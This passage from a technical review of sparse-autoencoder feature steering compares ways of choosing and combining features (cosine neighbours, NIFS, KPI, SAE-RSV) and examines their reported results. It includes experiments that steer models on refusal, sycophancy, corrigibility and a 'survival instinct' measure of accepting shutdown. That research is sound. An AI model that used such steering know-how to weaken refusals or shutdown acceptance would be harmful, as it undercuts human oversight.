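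| Differing values in relationships | Women's health at work (0.536) | Coding errors (0.441) |
| Medical test results | Punctuation marking pauses (0.442) | Names of notable figures (0.215) |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity (0.201) | Strong negative reactions (0.192) |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration (0.278) | Profanity (0.237) |

Judging by their descriptions, some of the best matches have lower cosines than the strangest ones. The cosine is only 0.20 for strong frustration and profanity, but 0.44 for differing values in relationships and coding errors.

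The low cosines may arise because Liu and colleagues searched only features that already scored well on the task, not the whole dictionary of 65,536. The anger feature may have closer neighbours among the rest. This doesn't explain the high cosines. For those, either some descriptions are wrong, or the decoder vectors share something the descriptions leave out, such as a style of writing.

Liu and colleagues use a threshold to argue that their neighbours are not chance matches. Suppose an SAE had F decoder vectors pointing in random directions in a space of D dimensions. The threshold is

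ε = √(12 ln F / D)

and the probability that even one pair has a cosine above it is about 2/F. With F = 65,536 and D = 2,304, the threshold is 0.24 and the probability is about 1 in 33,000. On the toxicity task, the average cosine between features and their neighbours stayed above 0.24 across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes. That is good evidence that the vectors are not randomly arranged.

The average of 0.29 across the ten pairs in the table is not evidence that the neighbours have related meanings. Only four pairs are above 0.24, and they include the three that look unrelated. Without those three, the average falls to 0.22.

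Two features can be related even if their cosine is below 0.24, because the threshold is conservative. Among 65,536 random vectors, which form about two billion pairs, the highest cosine would probably be about 0.13, well below the anger feature's cosines of 0.20 and 0.19.

Random vectors are an easy standard to beat, because training doesn't produce random vectors. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that the cosines between features and their nearest neighbours are well above what random directions would give. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured 100 features in an SAE of the same size, trained on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.55, so 0.24 is low by that standard.

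There is still a good argument for using cosine, because steering adds decoder vectors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are only 0.32 apart, so adding either one should have nearly the same effect. At a cosine of 0.44 they are 1.06 apart, which is closer to the 1.41 that separates perpendicular vectors. A very high cosine is therefore much stronger evidence than a moderate one that two features will steer similarly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosine is the right way to find redundant features, because similar encoders may reflect only the pressure to keep few features active.

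Cosine similarity has also tracked steering effects in at least one experiment. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from one important feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and finds the most similar feature in each of the other layers. Both the cosine similarity and the steering effect tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. However, this experiment compared features across layers, while expansion usually adds features from the same layer.

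### What descriptions leave out

A language model writes most published feature descriptions by summarising passages where the feature is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested some of these descriptions on Llama 3.1 8B. One feature described as "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

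Layer 18 of the same model has five features whose descriptions mention coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues listed ten words or phrases that fitted its description, then measured how active all five features were on each list. Only two of the five features were the most active on their own list.

They also steered with each of the five features on the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the model normally completed with "a margarita". At strength 2, three changed the answer to coffee and two left it as a margarita. At strength 5, one of those two also changed it to coffee. The other, described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", changed it to a glass of cold water. That feature was active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". These individual examples show that descriptions can mislead, but not how often.

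A feature's description can also be right about when the feature is active but wrong about what steering with it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that the usual test of a description, steering with one feature at one strength, is too narrow. They tried a range of strengths and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions.

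One feature in a small Qwen model was most active when the model said it had no thoughts or feelings. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions like "Are you sentient?" Adding the feature lowered that figure to 34% at strength 500 and to zero at strength 1,000, although it should have raised it. At strength 500 the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but most of those answers were repetitive.

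The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where subtracting a similar feature reduced disclaimers, as its description would suggest, but also made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from about 6% without steering. The vocabulary was as varied as in normal answers. A feature described as "anger" could likewise produce furious letters at one strength and wounded, reproachful ones at another.

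### Features that appear together

Measuring whether features are active on the same text avoids descriptions altogether. A common formula is another cosine, this time between the features' activity levels:

similarity(j, k) = mean(zⱼzₖ) / √(mean(zⱼ²) × mean(zₖ²))

Here zⱼ and zₖ are the activity of the two features on a token, and the means are over many tokens.

The formula does badly on split features. If the separate features for angry complaints, threats and sarcasm are never active on the same token, zⱼzₖ is always zero and they look unrelated. Averaging activity over whole letters instead of single tokens would help, because one letter can contain a complaint, a threat and some sarcasm. But it would also make anger look related to landlords and heating, which come up in the same letters.

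*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same confusion between features that represent parts of one thing and features for things that merely occur together. It adds that features active almost everywhere will seem related to everything. Ronge and colleagues found one such feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which was described as being about climate change but was active on nearly 97% of tokens.

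Some features would never appear in such a comparison. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes a group of features whose nearest neighbours by cosine similarity never activated in more than 250 million tokens. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how a decoder vector can point in the right direction even though its encoder almost never selects it. Such a vector might still work for steering, because steering does not use the encoder.

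*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active together. Both can happen even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly.

Labelled examples provide information about what the user wants, much as relevance judgments do in search. The researcher looks for features whose activity differs between angry and calm text. But if most of the angry text is about late deliveries, a feature for parcels will also score well. Liu and colleagues used toxic sentences paired with non-toxic versions, which should have removed most differences in subject. Even so, the top five features included one for creativity in the arts and one for medical test results.

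### Detecting anger and producing it

The first four measures in the opening table don't test what happens when someone steers with a feature. Arad and colleagues designed a quick test that does. They first multiply the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word predictions, after the model's usual rescaling. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature's activity greatly increased, and find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens among the model's predictions for the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

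(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is this value with steering minus its value without steering. It is close to 1 if the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next, and close to 0 if it has no such effect. The hair feature described earlier scored 0.81, while the feature for "primary" scored 0.000005.

To measure detection, they calculated the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that were also among its 20 promoted tokens. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly on both tests. Features in the first half of the layers tended to detect, and those in the last third tended to produce.

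Removing features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores for SAE steering. Part of that improvement came from differences in the test, because their unfiltered features also beat the published scores. Filtering alone raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

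The output score may be too strict for a behaviour like anger. It measures only the effect on the next token, whereas anger can build over several paragraphs without any particular word becoming likely. Features in the middle layers mostly had low scores on both tests, yet Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best there, so a low score in those layers is weak evidence that a feature can't steer.

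A high output score also doesn't show that two features are related, since features for anger and for hair could both score 0.8. To measure relatedness, Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity between the two features' effects on the output. They remove each feature's contribution from the activation, record how the output changes, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes.

Comparing features by their effect on the output can reveal relationships that decoder cosine misses. For example, suppose the later layers add the first two numbers of an activation, and a higher sum makes the text angrier. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the activation raises the sum by 1, so the two vectors have the same effect even though they are perpendicular and their cosine is zero. Real models are far more complicated, but different directions can also produce similar outputs in them.

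Which features count as neighbours also depends on the prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many different contexts in Gemma 2 2B and compared the changes in the model's predictions. The changes rarely pointed in a single direction. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had somewhat more organised effects than features that help with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They didn't test emotions, so we don't know how consistent an anger feature would be, but two features that look alike on ten chat prompts may well differ on other kinds of text, such as a letter to a landlord.

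### Features that matter only in combination

Comparing features in pairs can miss what they do as a group. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked three features from the Qwen model because all three were more active when the model answered introspective questions in its usual philosophical vocabulary. The features' descriptions were about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. The cosines between them were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so a search by cosine would probably not have grouped them.

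Suppressing any one of the three at strength 500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre, but suppressing all three at that strength often ruined them. A recipe for tomato soup kept its layout, but meaningless codes replaced much of the content.

The combined vector was nearly twice as long as each single vector, so its greater length could explain some of this. The researchers therefore compared other interventions of about the same size and counted how many outputs contained these placeholder codes.

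| Intervention | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The effect clearly depends on the direction as well as the size of the push. The comparison with a single feature is less certain because the counts are small. The other sets of three often made the model repeat itself but did not produce the codes. In Gemma 2 2B, where the three features were almost exactly perpendicular, adding them together at strength 200 ruined 58% of answers to unrelated requests, while adding one of them at the same strength ruined none.

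*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) describes how two features that each have a low cosine similarity with a later feature can still activate it together, because their combined contribution moves the activation far enough. Testing neighbours one at a time would miss this combined effect, just as testing expansion terms individually misses theirs.

### Steering in crowded regions

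Steering with one feature already moves the activation in the directions of its neighbours. If a seed feature and a neighbour have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding the seed at strength 10 also moves the activation by 5 in the neighbour's direction. Khan and colleagues reasoned that a feature with many close neighbours should need less strength to change a behaviour, provided the neighbours also promote that behaviour.

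They tested this on refusal. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength that raised the share of refusals by 10 percentage points across 100 prompts. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between the feature and its 50 nearest neighbours, then calculated the rank correlation between crowding and required strength. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that more crowded features always needed less strength, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

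| Model and layer | Features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, smaller dictionary | 88 | −0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |

These figures leave out features that never reached the 10-point target. Crowding helped to rank features by the strength they needed, but not to predict that strength. The relationship disappeared near the end of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3 8B, it was close to zero among features that reached the target, and the features that never reached it tended to be more crowded.

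To check their explanation, Khan and colleagues measured how closely each feature's neighbours pointed toward refusal in Gemma 2 9B. The average cosine was 0.129 for the neighbours of easily steered features and 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. This fits the idea that the neighbours help, but the easily steered features may point toward refusal themselves, in which case their neighbours would tend to do so too.

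If the explanation is right, adding very close neighbours to a crowded seed is mostly another way of increasing its strength.

Knowing which features were active on the same text added little to the predictions, but this test was weak because Khan and colleagues measured activity on only 99 prompts. In the Gemma 2 9B layer with the strongest crowding result, 59 of the 75 features were not active on any of those prompts, so they automatically scored zero.

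Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so a crowded feature might be easy to steer with but also cause unintended changes in other behaviours. Cosine similarity alone is unlikely to predict those changes well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected others.

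## Does adding neighbouring features improve control?

In the few tests so far, adding related features has usually improved steering modestly. In one study, adding features with relevant descriptions produced an average gain of about 7 percentage points. In another, replacing some of the selected features with neighbouring ones typically produced a gain of 1 or 2 points. A third got better results by steering with far fewer features than usual. Differences in what each study added, what it removed and how strongly it steered help reconcile these results.

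### Retrieving missing features by their descriptions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, deliberately start with little data. They compute a difference of means for Llama 3 8B Instruct from only 50 pairs of examples, then use an SAE with about 65,000 features to repair it. Their method, SAE-RSV, has the same form as Rocchio's rule:

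v′ = α₁ × seed − α₂ × noise + α₃ × retrieved

| Part | Rocchio's rule | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The user's query | The difference of means |
| Add | Average of relevant documents | Average of relevant features missing from the seed |
| Subtract | Average of non-relevant documents | Weighted average of irrelevant features in the seed |
| Judge | The user | GPT-4o-mini, reading feature descriptions |

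One of the five behaviours is myopic reward, which means preferring a small gain now to a larger one later. For example, one training question offers a little candy now or more candy later. The features that were more active on the impatient answers included ones for numbers and for government authority, which have nothing to do with impatience. GPT-4o-mini classified each of the more active features as relevant or irrelevant based on its description. It found an average of about 8 relevant features per behaviour and 104 irrelevant ones, which make up the noise term.

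To find what the seed is missing, a text-embedding model turns each feature's description into a vector. Every feature that the training examples did not bring in then gets a score:

score = average cosine with relevant descriptions − average cosine with irrelevant descriptions

Suppose a description about quick action has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the relevant descriptions and 0.1 with the irrelevant ones. Its score is the difference, 0.4. A description about numbers in emergency reports might have averages of 0.4 and 0.3, and so score 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then checks the highest-scoring descriptions, this time also reading the tokens on which each feature is most active.

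That check rejected most candidates, keeping 52 of 600 over all five behaviours. It kept 12 of 20 for sycophancy but only 13 of 500 for "survival instinct", which here means calmly accepting being switched off. Choosing features by similar descriptions alone would have added mostly irrelevant ones, so SAE-RSV is closer to judged feedback than to pseudo-relevance feedback. However, the judge has no information about what steering with a feature does, and some of its decisions are debatable. It accepted a feature for uncertainty about survival as relevant to accepting shutdown, and it rejected one for gratitude and acknowledgement as irrelevant to sycophancy.

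The subtraction is also less exact than Rocchio's. Suppose an irrelevant feature's activity averages 5.0 on the positive examples and 4.9 on the negative ones. It contributes only 0.1 to the difference of means, but SAE-RSV weights it by 5.0 in the noise term. Subtracting the noise can therefore push some features well below where they started instead of just removing them from the seed.

### How much came from adding?

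Wang and colleagues tested each direction on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer showed the behaviour. The table shows the percentage of answers that did.

| Behaviour | No steering | Seed | Seed, noise subtracted | Seed, features added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Corrigibility | 88 | 86 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
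| Hallucination | 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Myopic reward | 24 | 34 | 38 | 40 | 44 |
| Survival instinct | 72 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Average | 37.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 56.4 |

Adding features raised the average by 7.2 points and subtracting noise raised it by 3.6, so two-thirds of the improvement came from adding. In every row, the two separate gains add up exactly to the gain from doing both. Such an exact match is surprising for scores based on 50 yes-or-no judgments, and is a good reason to replicate the experiment.

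On sycophancy, the rise from 20% to 34% means 17 successes instead of 10. With 50 questions, that is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But all five behaviours moved the same way. Averaged over the five, the full gain of 10.8 points is about 3.1 standard errors, and the gain from adding alone is about 2. (These are rough figures that treat the two sets of answers as independent.)

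The tuning is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues chose the weights for each behaviour individually and don't mention using a separate set of questions to do so. For corrigibility, they report 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃, and the 98% in the table is the best result. The average is 90.4%, which is 4 points better than the seed and only 2 points better than no steering.

In the same 25 results, the weight on the retrieved features affected success more than the subtraction weight did. Averaged over the subtraction weights, success rose from 87% at the lowest weight on the retrieved features to 94% at the highest. Changing the subtraction weight moved average success only between about 90% and 92%.

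Raising the weight on the retrieved features also makes the steering stronger overall, which could explain some of that rise. Wang and colleagues partly controlled for this by first setting the seed's strength as high as possible without spoiling the text. They did not try adding random features at the same weight, which would have shown whether the choice of features mattered.

On survival instinct, steering with about five or fewer features had little effect. The method overtook the plain seed at 13 features, peaked at around 15 to 20, and declined as more were added.

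Wang and colleagues tested SAE-RSV on sycophancy with 10, 50 and 1,000 training pairs, and its advantage stayed about the same, although query expansion would lead us to expect smaller gains as the seed improves. With 10 pairs, SAE-RSV matched a plain difference of means built from 1,000. The test covered only one behaviour, but it suggests that more examples of the same kind don't necessarily fill the gaps in a seed.

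### Giving some places to neighbours

Liu and colleagues keep the number of features fixed and change which ones fill the places. Their method, NIFS, works with any technique that scores features and steers with the top k:

1. Put the 2k highest-scoring features in a pool.
2. Make the top feature a core feature, and add its β nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine.
3. Do the same for the next feature down, and stop when there are k features in all.
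4. Multiply each neighbour's usual strength by its highest cosine with any core feature.

With k = 100 and β = 4, this gives about 20 core features and 80 neighbours, assuming the core features' neighbourhoods don't overlap. A feature originally ranked 60th keeps its place only if it is close to one of the core features. The profanity feature from the toxicity task had a highest cosine of 0.237, so it would get about 24% of its usual strength.

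Two tests gave reasons to distrust the original ranking. In the first, as the number of top features used for steering increased from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. The second test kept the top 50 features and filled the other 50 places at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets did better than the original top 100.

The NIFS experiments cover three tasks. In the first, knowledge conflicts, a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the passage says that Edison invented the telephone, steering succeeds when the model answers "Edison" instead of "Bell". The other two tasks are making film reviews more positive and making text less toxic. The table shows the gain in percentage points from adding NIFS to each of four scoring methods.

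| Scoring method | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Sentiment | Toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffmean (average activity) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SAIF (how often active) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| STA (both) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SpARE (mutual information) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

All 24 scores rose, by a median of 1.2 points, and 17 of the gains were statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 scores rose, by up to 2.8 points. Fluency scores hardly changed. The improvement is consistent but small enough that most users wouldn't notice it.

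The largest gain, 4.5 points, is one of the least trustworthy. It comes from Diffmean on Llama 2 7B, where using more than 100 features made the model produce meaningless text, which counts as a success because it isn't toxic. Liu and colleagues used only 100 features in this case to avoid the problem, but an improved toxicity score could still mean that the model's text is starting to lose coherence.

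They also suggest that NIFS helps most when the original method is already strong. The results for Llama 2 7B give this some support, but on Gemma 2 2B the weakest method gained the most on all three tasks. In information retrieval, query expansion helped weak retrievers more, and these results don't settle whether the same pattern holds for steering.

### Do the neighbours have to be similar?

The most informative test in Liu and colleagues' paper replaces the neighbours with something else. It uses the toxicity task on Gemma 2 2B.

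| Features used | Diffmean | SAIF | STA | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core features only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Core plus random features from the pool | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Ten times as many top features | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Original top k | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Core plus neighbours (NIFS) | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

Comparing the first and last rows is the closest test of whether expanding a fixed seed helps. Adding neighbours to the core features improved success by 3 to 6 points, while adding random features improved it by at most 1.3. The random features came from the same pool of high-scoring features, so this comparison is fairly demanding and gives good evidence that the cosine between decoder vectors is informative. But the core features plus neighbours beat the original top k by only 1.0 to 1.7 points.

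The original top k scores are also lower in this table than in the main results for the same model and task (68.6 instead of 73.8 for Diffmean, for example). The two experiments must have differed in some setting, so it is safer to compare scores within the table than across experiments.

The test lacks a version with the core features at higher strength. Suppose a core feature has four neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.25 to it, and all five normally have the same strength. Each neighbour gets a weight of 0.25 and contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 in the core feature's direction. Together, the four neighbours strengthen the core feature by 25%, while random features would hardly strengthen it. Part of the benefit of similar features could therefore come from strengthening a direction the seed already had.

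Liu and colleagues also varied β from 3 to 12 and found that success did not keep improving as neighbourhoods grew. With k = 100, there is room for about 25 core features when β is 3, but only about 8 when β is 12. Larger neighbourhoods therefore leave fewer core features, and the neighbours they add are less similar to the core. NIFS also depends on a good core, because irrelevant core features tend to bring in irrelevant neighbours.

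Reducing the neighbours' strength seems to help, but the paper mislabels the results. It presents them as toxicity results for Gemma 2 2B, but the baseline scores (68.49, 68.93, 69.97 and 69.71) exactly match those it gives elsewhere for knowledge conflicts on Llama 2 7B. A fuller table repeats the mistake and appears to swap the headings for the two tasks. If all the numbers belong to Llama 2 7B, adding the chosen neighbours at full strength raised scores by an average of 1.0 point over the original methods, and reducing their strength added another 0.8. The reduction improved scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

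### Steering with a handful of features

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues improve steering mainly by leaving features out. They compare their method, KPI, with what they call mass steering, which uses every feature that passes a correlation threshold, sometimes more than 50 in a single layer.

The main example of mass steering is SpARE, which *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) introduced for knowledge conflicts, where a passage contradicts the model's memory. SpARE picks features whose activity helps predict which of the two the model will follow. It then adds the features that favour the desired source and removes those that favour the other.

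Zhang and colleagues first steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time, using features that are more active when the model follows the passage. In layers 30 and 31, most of these features had little effect on their own, but a few worked better alone than all of them did together. In layer 30, the most useful feature ranked fairly low by correlation, so a mass-steering method would have to include many weaker features to reach it.

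KPI tries to find the useful ones by looking at how features affect each other:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten features with the strongest correlation.
2. Steer with each one separately on ten examples, and record the five features in that layer and each later layer whose activity rises most.
3. Rank the candidates by how many others raise their activity in this way.
4. Steer with the highest-ranked features one at a time on 200 examples, and find the layer that contains the most effective one.
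5. Steer with the highest-ranked features from that layer and the layers before it.

A feature that many others activate probably combines their effects. A feature that correlates with the behaviour but that few others activate may only be a by-product. Step 4 then tests the best candidates directly. On Gemma 2 9B, KPI finally selected 11 features for the NQ-Swap dataset and 8 for the Macnoise dataset.

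The test used only questions where the model's original answer did not follow the passage, so accuracy without steering was close to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the passage after steering.

| Model | NQ-Swap: SpARE | KPI | Macnoise: SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

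KPI won all six comparisons. The paper describes its average improvement as 18%, which is a relative figure. The average gain is 10.1 percentage points, and more than half of that comes from Gemma 2 9B on Macnoise. Without that result, the average gain is 5.6 points.

KPI's features also worked better than SpARE's on new material. Zhang and colleagues applied the settings from these two datasets to FaithEval, a set of longer passages written to support false answers. With the two Llama models, SpARE lowered accuracy from about 50% to between 11% and 22%, while KPI raised it to about 60%. With Gemma 2 9B, SpARE did much better and nearly matched KPI when it used the Macnoise settings.

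Even the study that argues for fewer features found that several well-chosen ones worked better than the best single one. On Gemma 2 9B, KPI's eight features together did better than any of them alone. Zhang and colleagues corrected 141 of Llama 3 8B's answers when they considered ten candidates per layer, but only 114 with five candidates and 132 with 30.

### Two improvements on the same method

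NIFS and KPI both improved SpARE on questions from NQ-Swap, even though they seem like opposites. NIFS raised SpARE's success rate by 1.6 points on Llama 2 7B, 0.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.6 on Gemma 3 12B. KPI raised it by 4.0, 1.8 and 9.8 points on its three models. KPI's gains are larger, but it had more room to improve because its test included only questions the model had got wrong. On the questions Liu and colleagues used to test NIFS, the unsteered models already followed the passage about 40% of the time.

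Both methods also remove features that SpARE would have used. NIFS replaces them with neighbours of stronger features, while KPI doesn't replace most of them. Some of the benefit of NIFS may therefore come from removing these features. Removal doesn't explain all of the benefit, though, because the version with core features plus random ones removed the same kind of features and did worse than the original.

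The SAE-RSV results fit this pattern too. Wang and colleagues started with a seed in which the SAE had found only about 8 relevant features and added about 10 more. The peak at 15 to 20 features is not far from KPI's range of 8 to 15 across its models. In all three studies, a long list of features chosen by correlation includes many that don't help, and the studies differ mainly in how they deal with those features.

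### Does it matter that KPI tests for causes?

KPI selects features partly by their effect when used for steering, while NIFS uses correlations and cosines. Other work supports selecting features by their effect. Arad and colleagues found that removing features with low output scores helped more than removing the same number at random, even in the later layers, where more features can steer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which worked better than no selection in all three models tested.

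But testing features one at a time doesn't reliably produce the best set. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) look for features whose activity while the model writes an answer correlates with getting the answer right. They compare steering with the single best feature, the best feature from each layer, and a pruned set that drops any feature that didn't help when tested alone. Here are the percentages correct for Gemma 2 2B on four of their eight tasks.

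| Task | No steering | One feature | One per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Avoiding stereotypes on ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Pruning helped on the stereotype questions and hurt on general knowledge. The differences on the last two tasks are much less certain because results varied widely between runs. Across all tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the pruned set did better in 8 comparisons and the full set in 6, with one tie. Testing each feature alone would drop any that help only in combination with others.

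Choosing features by correlation still worked far better than choosing them at random. When Cho and colleagues replaced their chosen features with random ones, again one per layer, accuracy on MMLU fell to 6%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the right format. Even when they restricted it to the four answer options, it scored only 29%, close to guessing.

KPI's advantage may therefore come partly from selecting features by their effect. But that can't be the only reason these studies differ, because NIFS doesn't test any feature's effect and still improved on methods that use the same correlations.

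### One layer or several?

KPI uses features from five layers of Gemma 2 9B, while SAE-RSV and NIFS each work in one layer. If a behaviour develops over several layers, features from different layers could add something that neighbours in the same layer can't. In Cho and colleagues' results, using one feature per layer beat using the best single feature in 11 of 15 comparisons.

Steering at more layers doesn't always help. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at every layer instead of one raised the rate of requested behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% on a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on a Mistral model. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that the best number of layers depended on the behaviour and on the method used to make the steering direction. On multiple-choice questions, difference-of-means directions worked best at two layers,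 while directions from another method worked best at one.

SpARE also steers in several layers, so the number of layers can't explain why KPI beat it, but the choice of layers might. On Gemma 2 9B, SpARE steered in layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, skipping layers 26 to 28. KPI found its most effective feature in layer 28. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's 43.0% score on Macnoise to this choice of layers. They may be right, but SpARE scored 69.5% on NQ-Swap using the same layers. Either way, the 33-point gap is poor evidence about how many features to use.

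Features in different layers can also be redundant. Zhang and colleagues took the decoder vector of their best feature from layer 28 and added it in earlier layers instead, where it worked about as well. If several of KPI's features point in similar directions, steering with all of them partly means adding one direction several times.

### Redundant features and steering strength

Features can be redundant in two ways, which affect steering differently. Some are near-duplicates, with almost the same decoder vector. Adding a near-duplicate to a steering direction mostly increases the steering strength, which a lower setting would undo. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that features with cosines above 0.7 were concentrated among the dominant features in a dictionary. In one SAE, for example, two features are active on the word "the" in different grammatical contexts.

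KPI's redundant features become active alongside the useful ones but have little effect of their own, so adding them lengthens the steering direction without changing the behaviour much. If we can push the activations only so far before the text becomes incoherent, these features use up some of that distance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce all the results above. Suppose each of five strong features has an effect of 1 on the behaviour, each neighbour has an effect of 0.2, and each weak feature has an effect of 0.04. Suppose also that the decoder vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that their effects add up.

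| Features | Total effect | Length of the sum | Effect per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strong, 45 weak | 6.80 | 7.07 | 0.96 |
| 5 strong only | 5.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 5 strong, 45 neighbours at full weight | 14.00 | 7.07 | 1.98 |
| 5 strong, 45 neighbours at a quarter of the weight | 7.25 | 2.80 | 2.59 |

If the steering strength stays fixed, the set of features with the largest total effect performs best. The strong features alone do worst, the original mix does better, and adding neighbours at reduced weight does better still. Liu and colleagues found this order in their controls, but they do not describe increasing the strength when they used the core features alone.

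The last column is a better guide if we instead raise the strength of each set until just before the text gets worse. In that comparison, the strong features alone easily beat the original mix, as in KPI. Zhang and colleagues made this adjustment because a small number of features needs a larger strength to have its full effect.

Adding neighbours helps in this example even when every set gets the same total push, but only at low weight. At full weight, they use more of that push than their contribution justifies. This agrees with the apparent benefit of reducing the neighbours' strength in NIFS. The example also suggests starting from KPI's features and adding their neighbours at low weight, a test that nobody has reported.

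Real features don't combine this simply, and a steering vector's length is only a rough guide to how much damage it does. In Khan and colleagues' tests, features with many close neighbours usually needed less steering strength, so two vectors of equal length can have quite different effects.

A better comparison would set both directions to shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) does when comparing steering methods. For an expanded direction, this would mean increasing the strength of the seed alone until it shifts the probabilities as much as the expanded direction does, then checking which produces more of the intended behaviour. SAE-RSV, NIFS and KPI have not yet been tested this way.

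## Does adding neighbours cause drift toward unintended concepts?

Adding neighbours can probably cause drift, but the evidence is indirect. Steering with even a single direction changes many behaviours unintentionally, and steering with a long list of features can do much more damage than steering with a short one. Neither finding comes from experiments that started from a seed and added its neighbours, so they suggest how expansion might cause drift but not how often it does.

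### Damage from a long list of features

The closest evidence comes from comparing KPI with SpARE. KPI, which uses a few features, was better than SpARE, which uses a long list, at making a model follow a passage that contradicted its memory. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* also tested both methods on questions where the passage agreed with the model's memory and the model already answered correctly, so steering should not change the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still correct after steering.

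| Model and dataset | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
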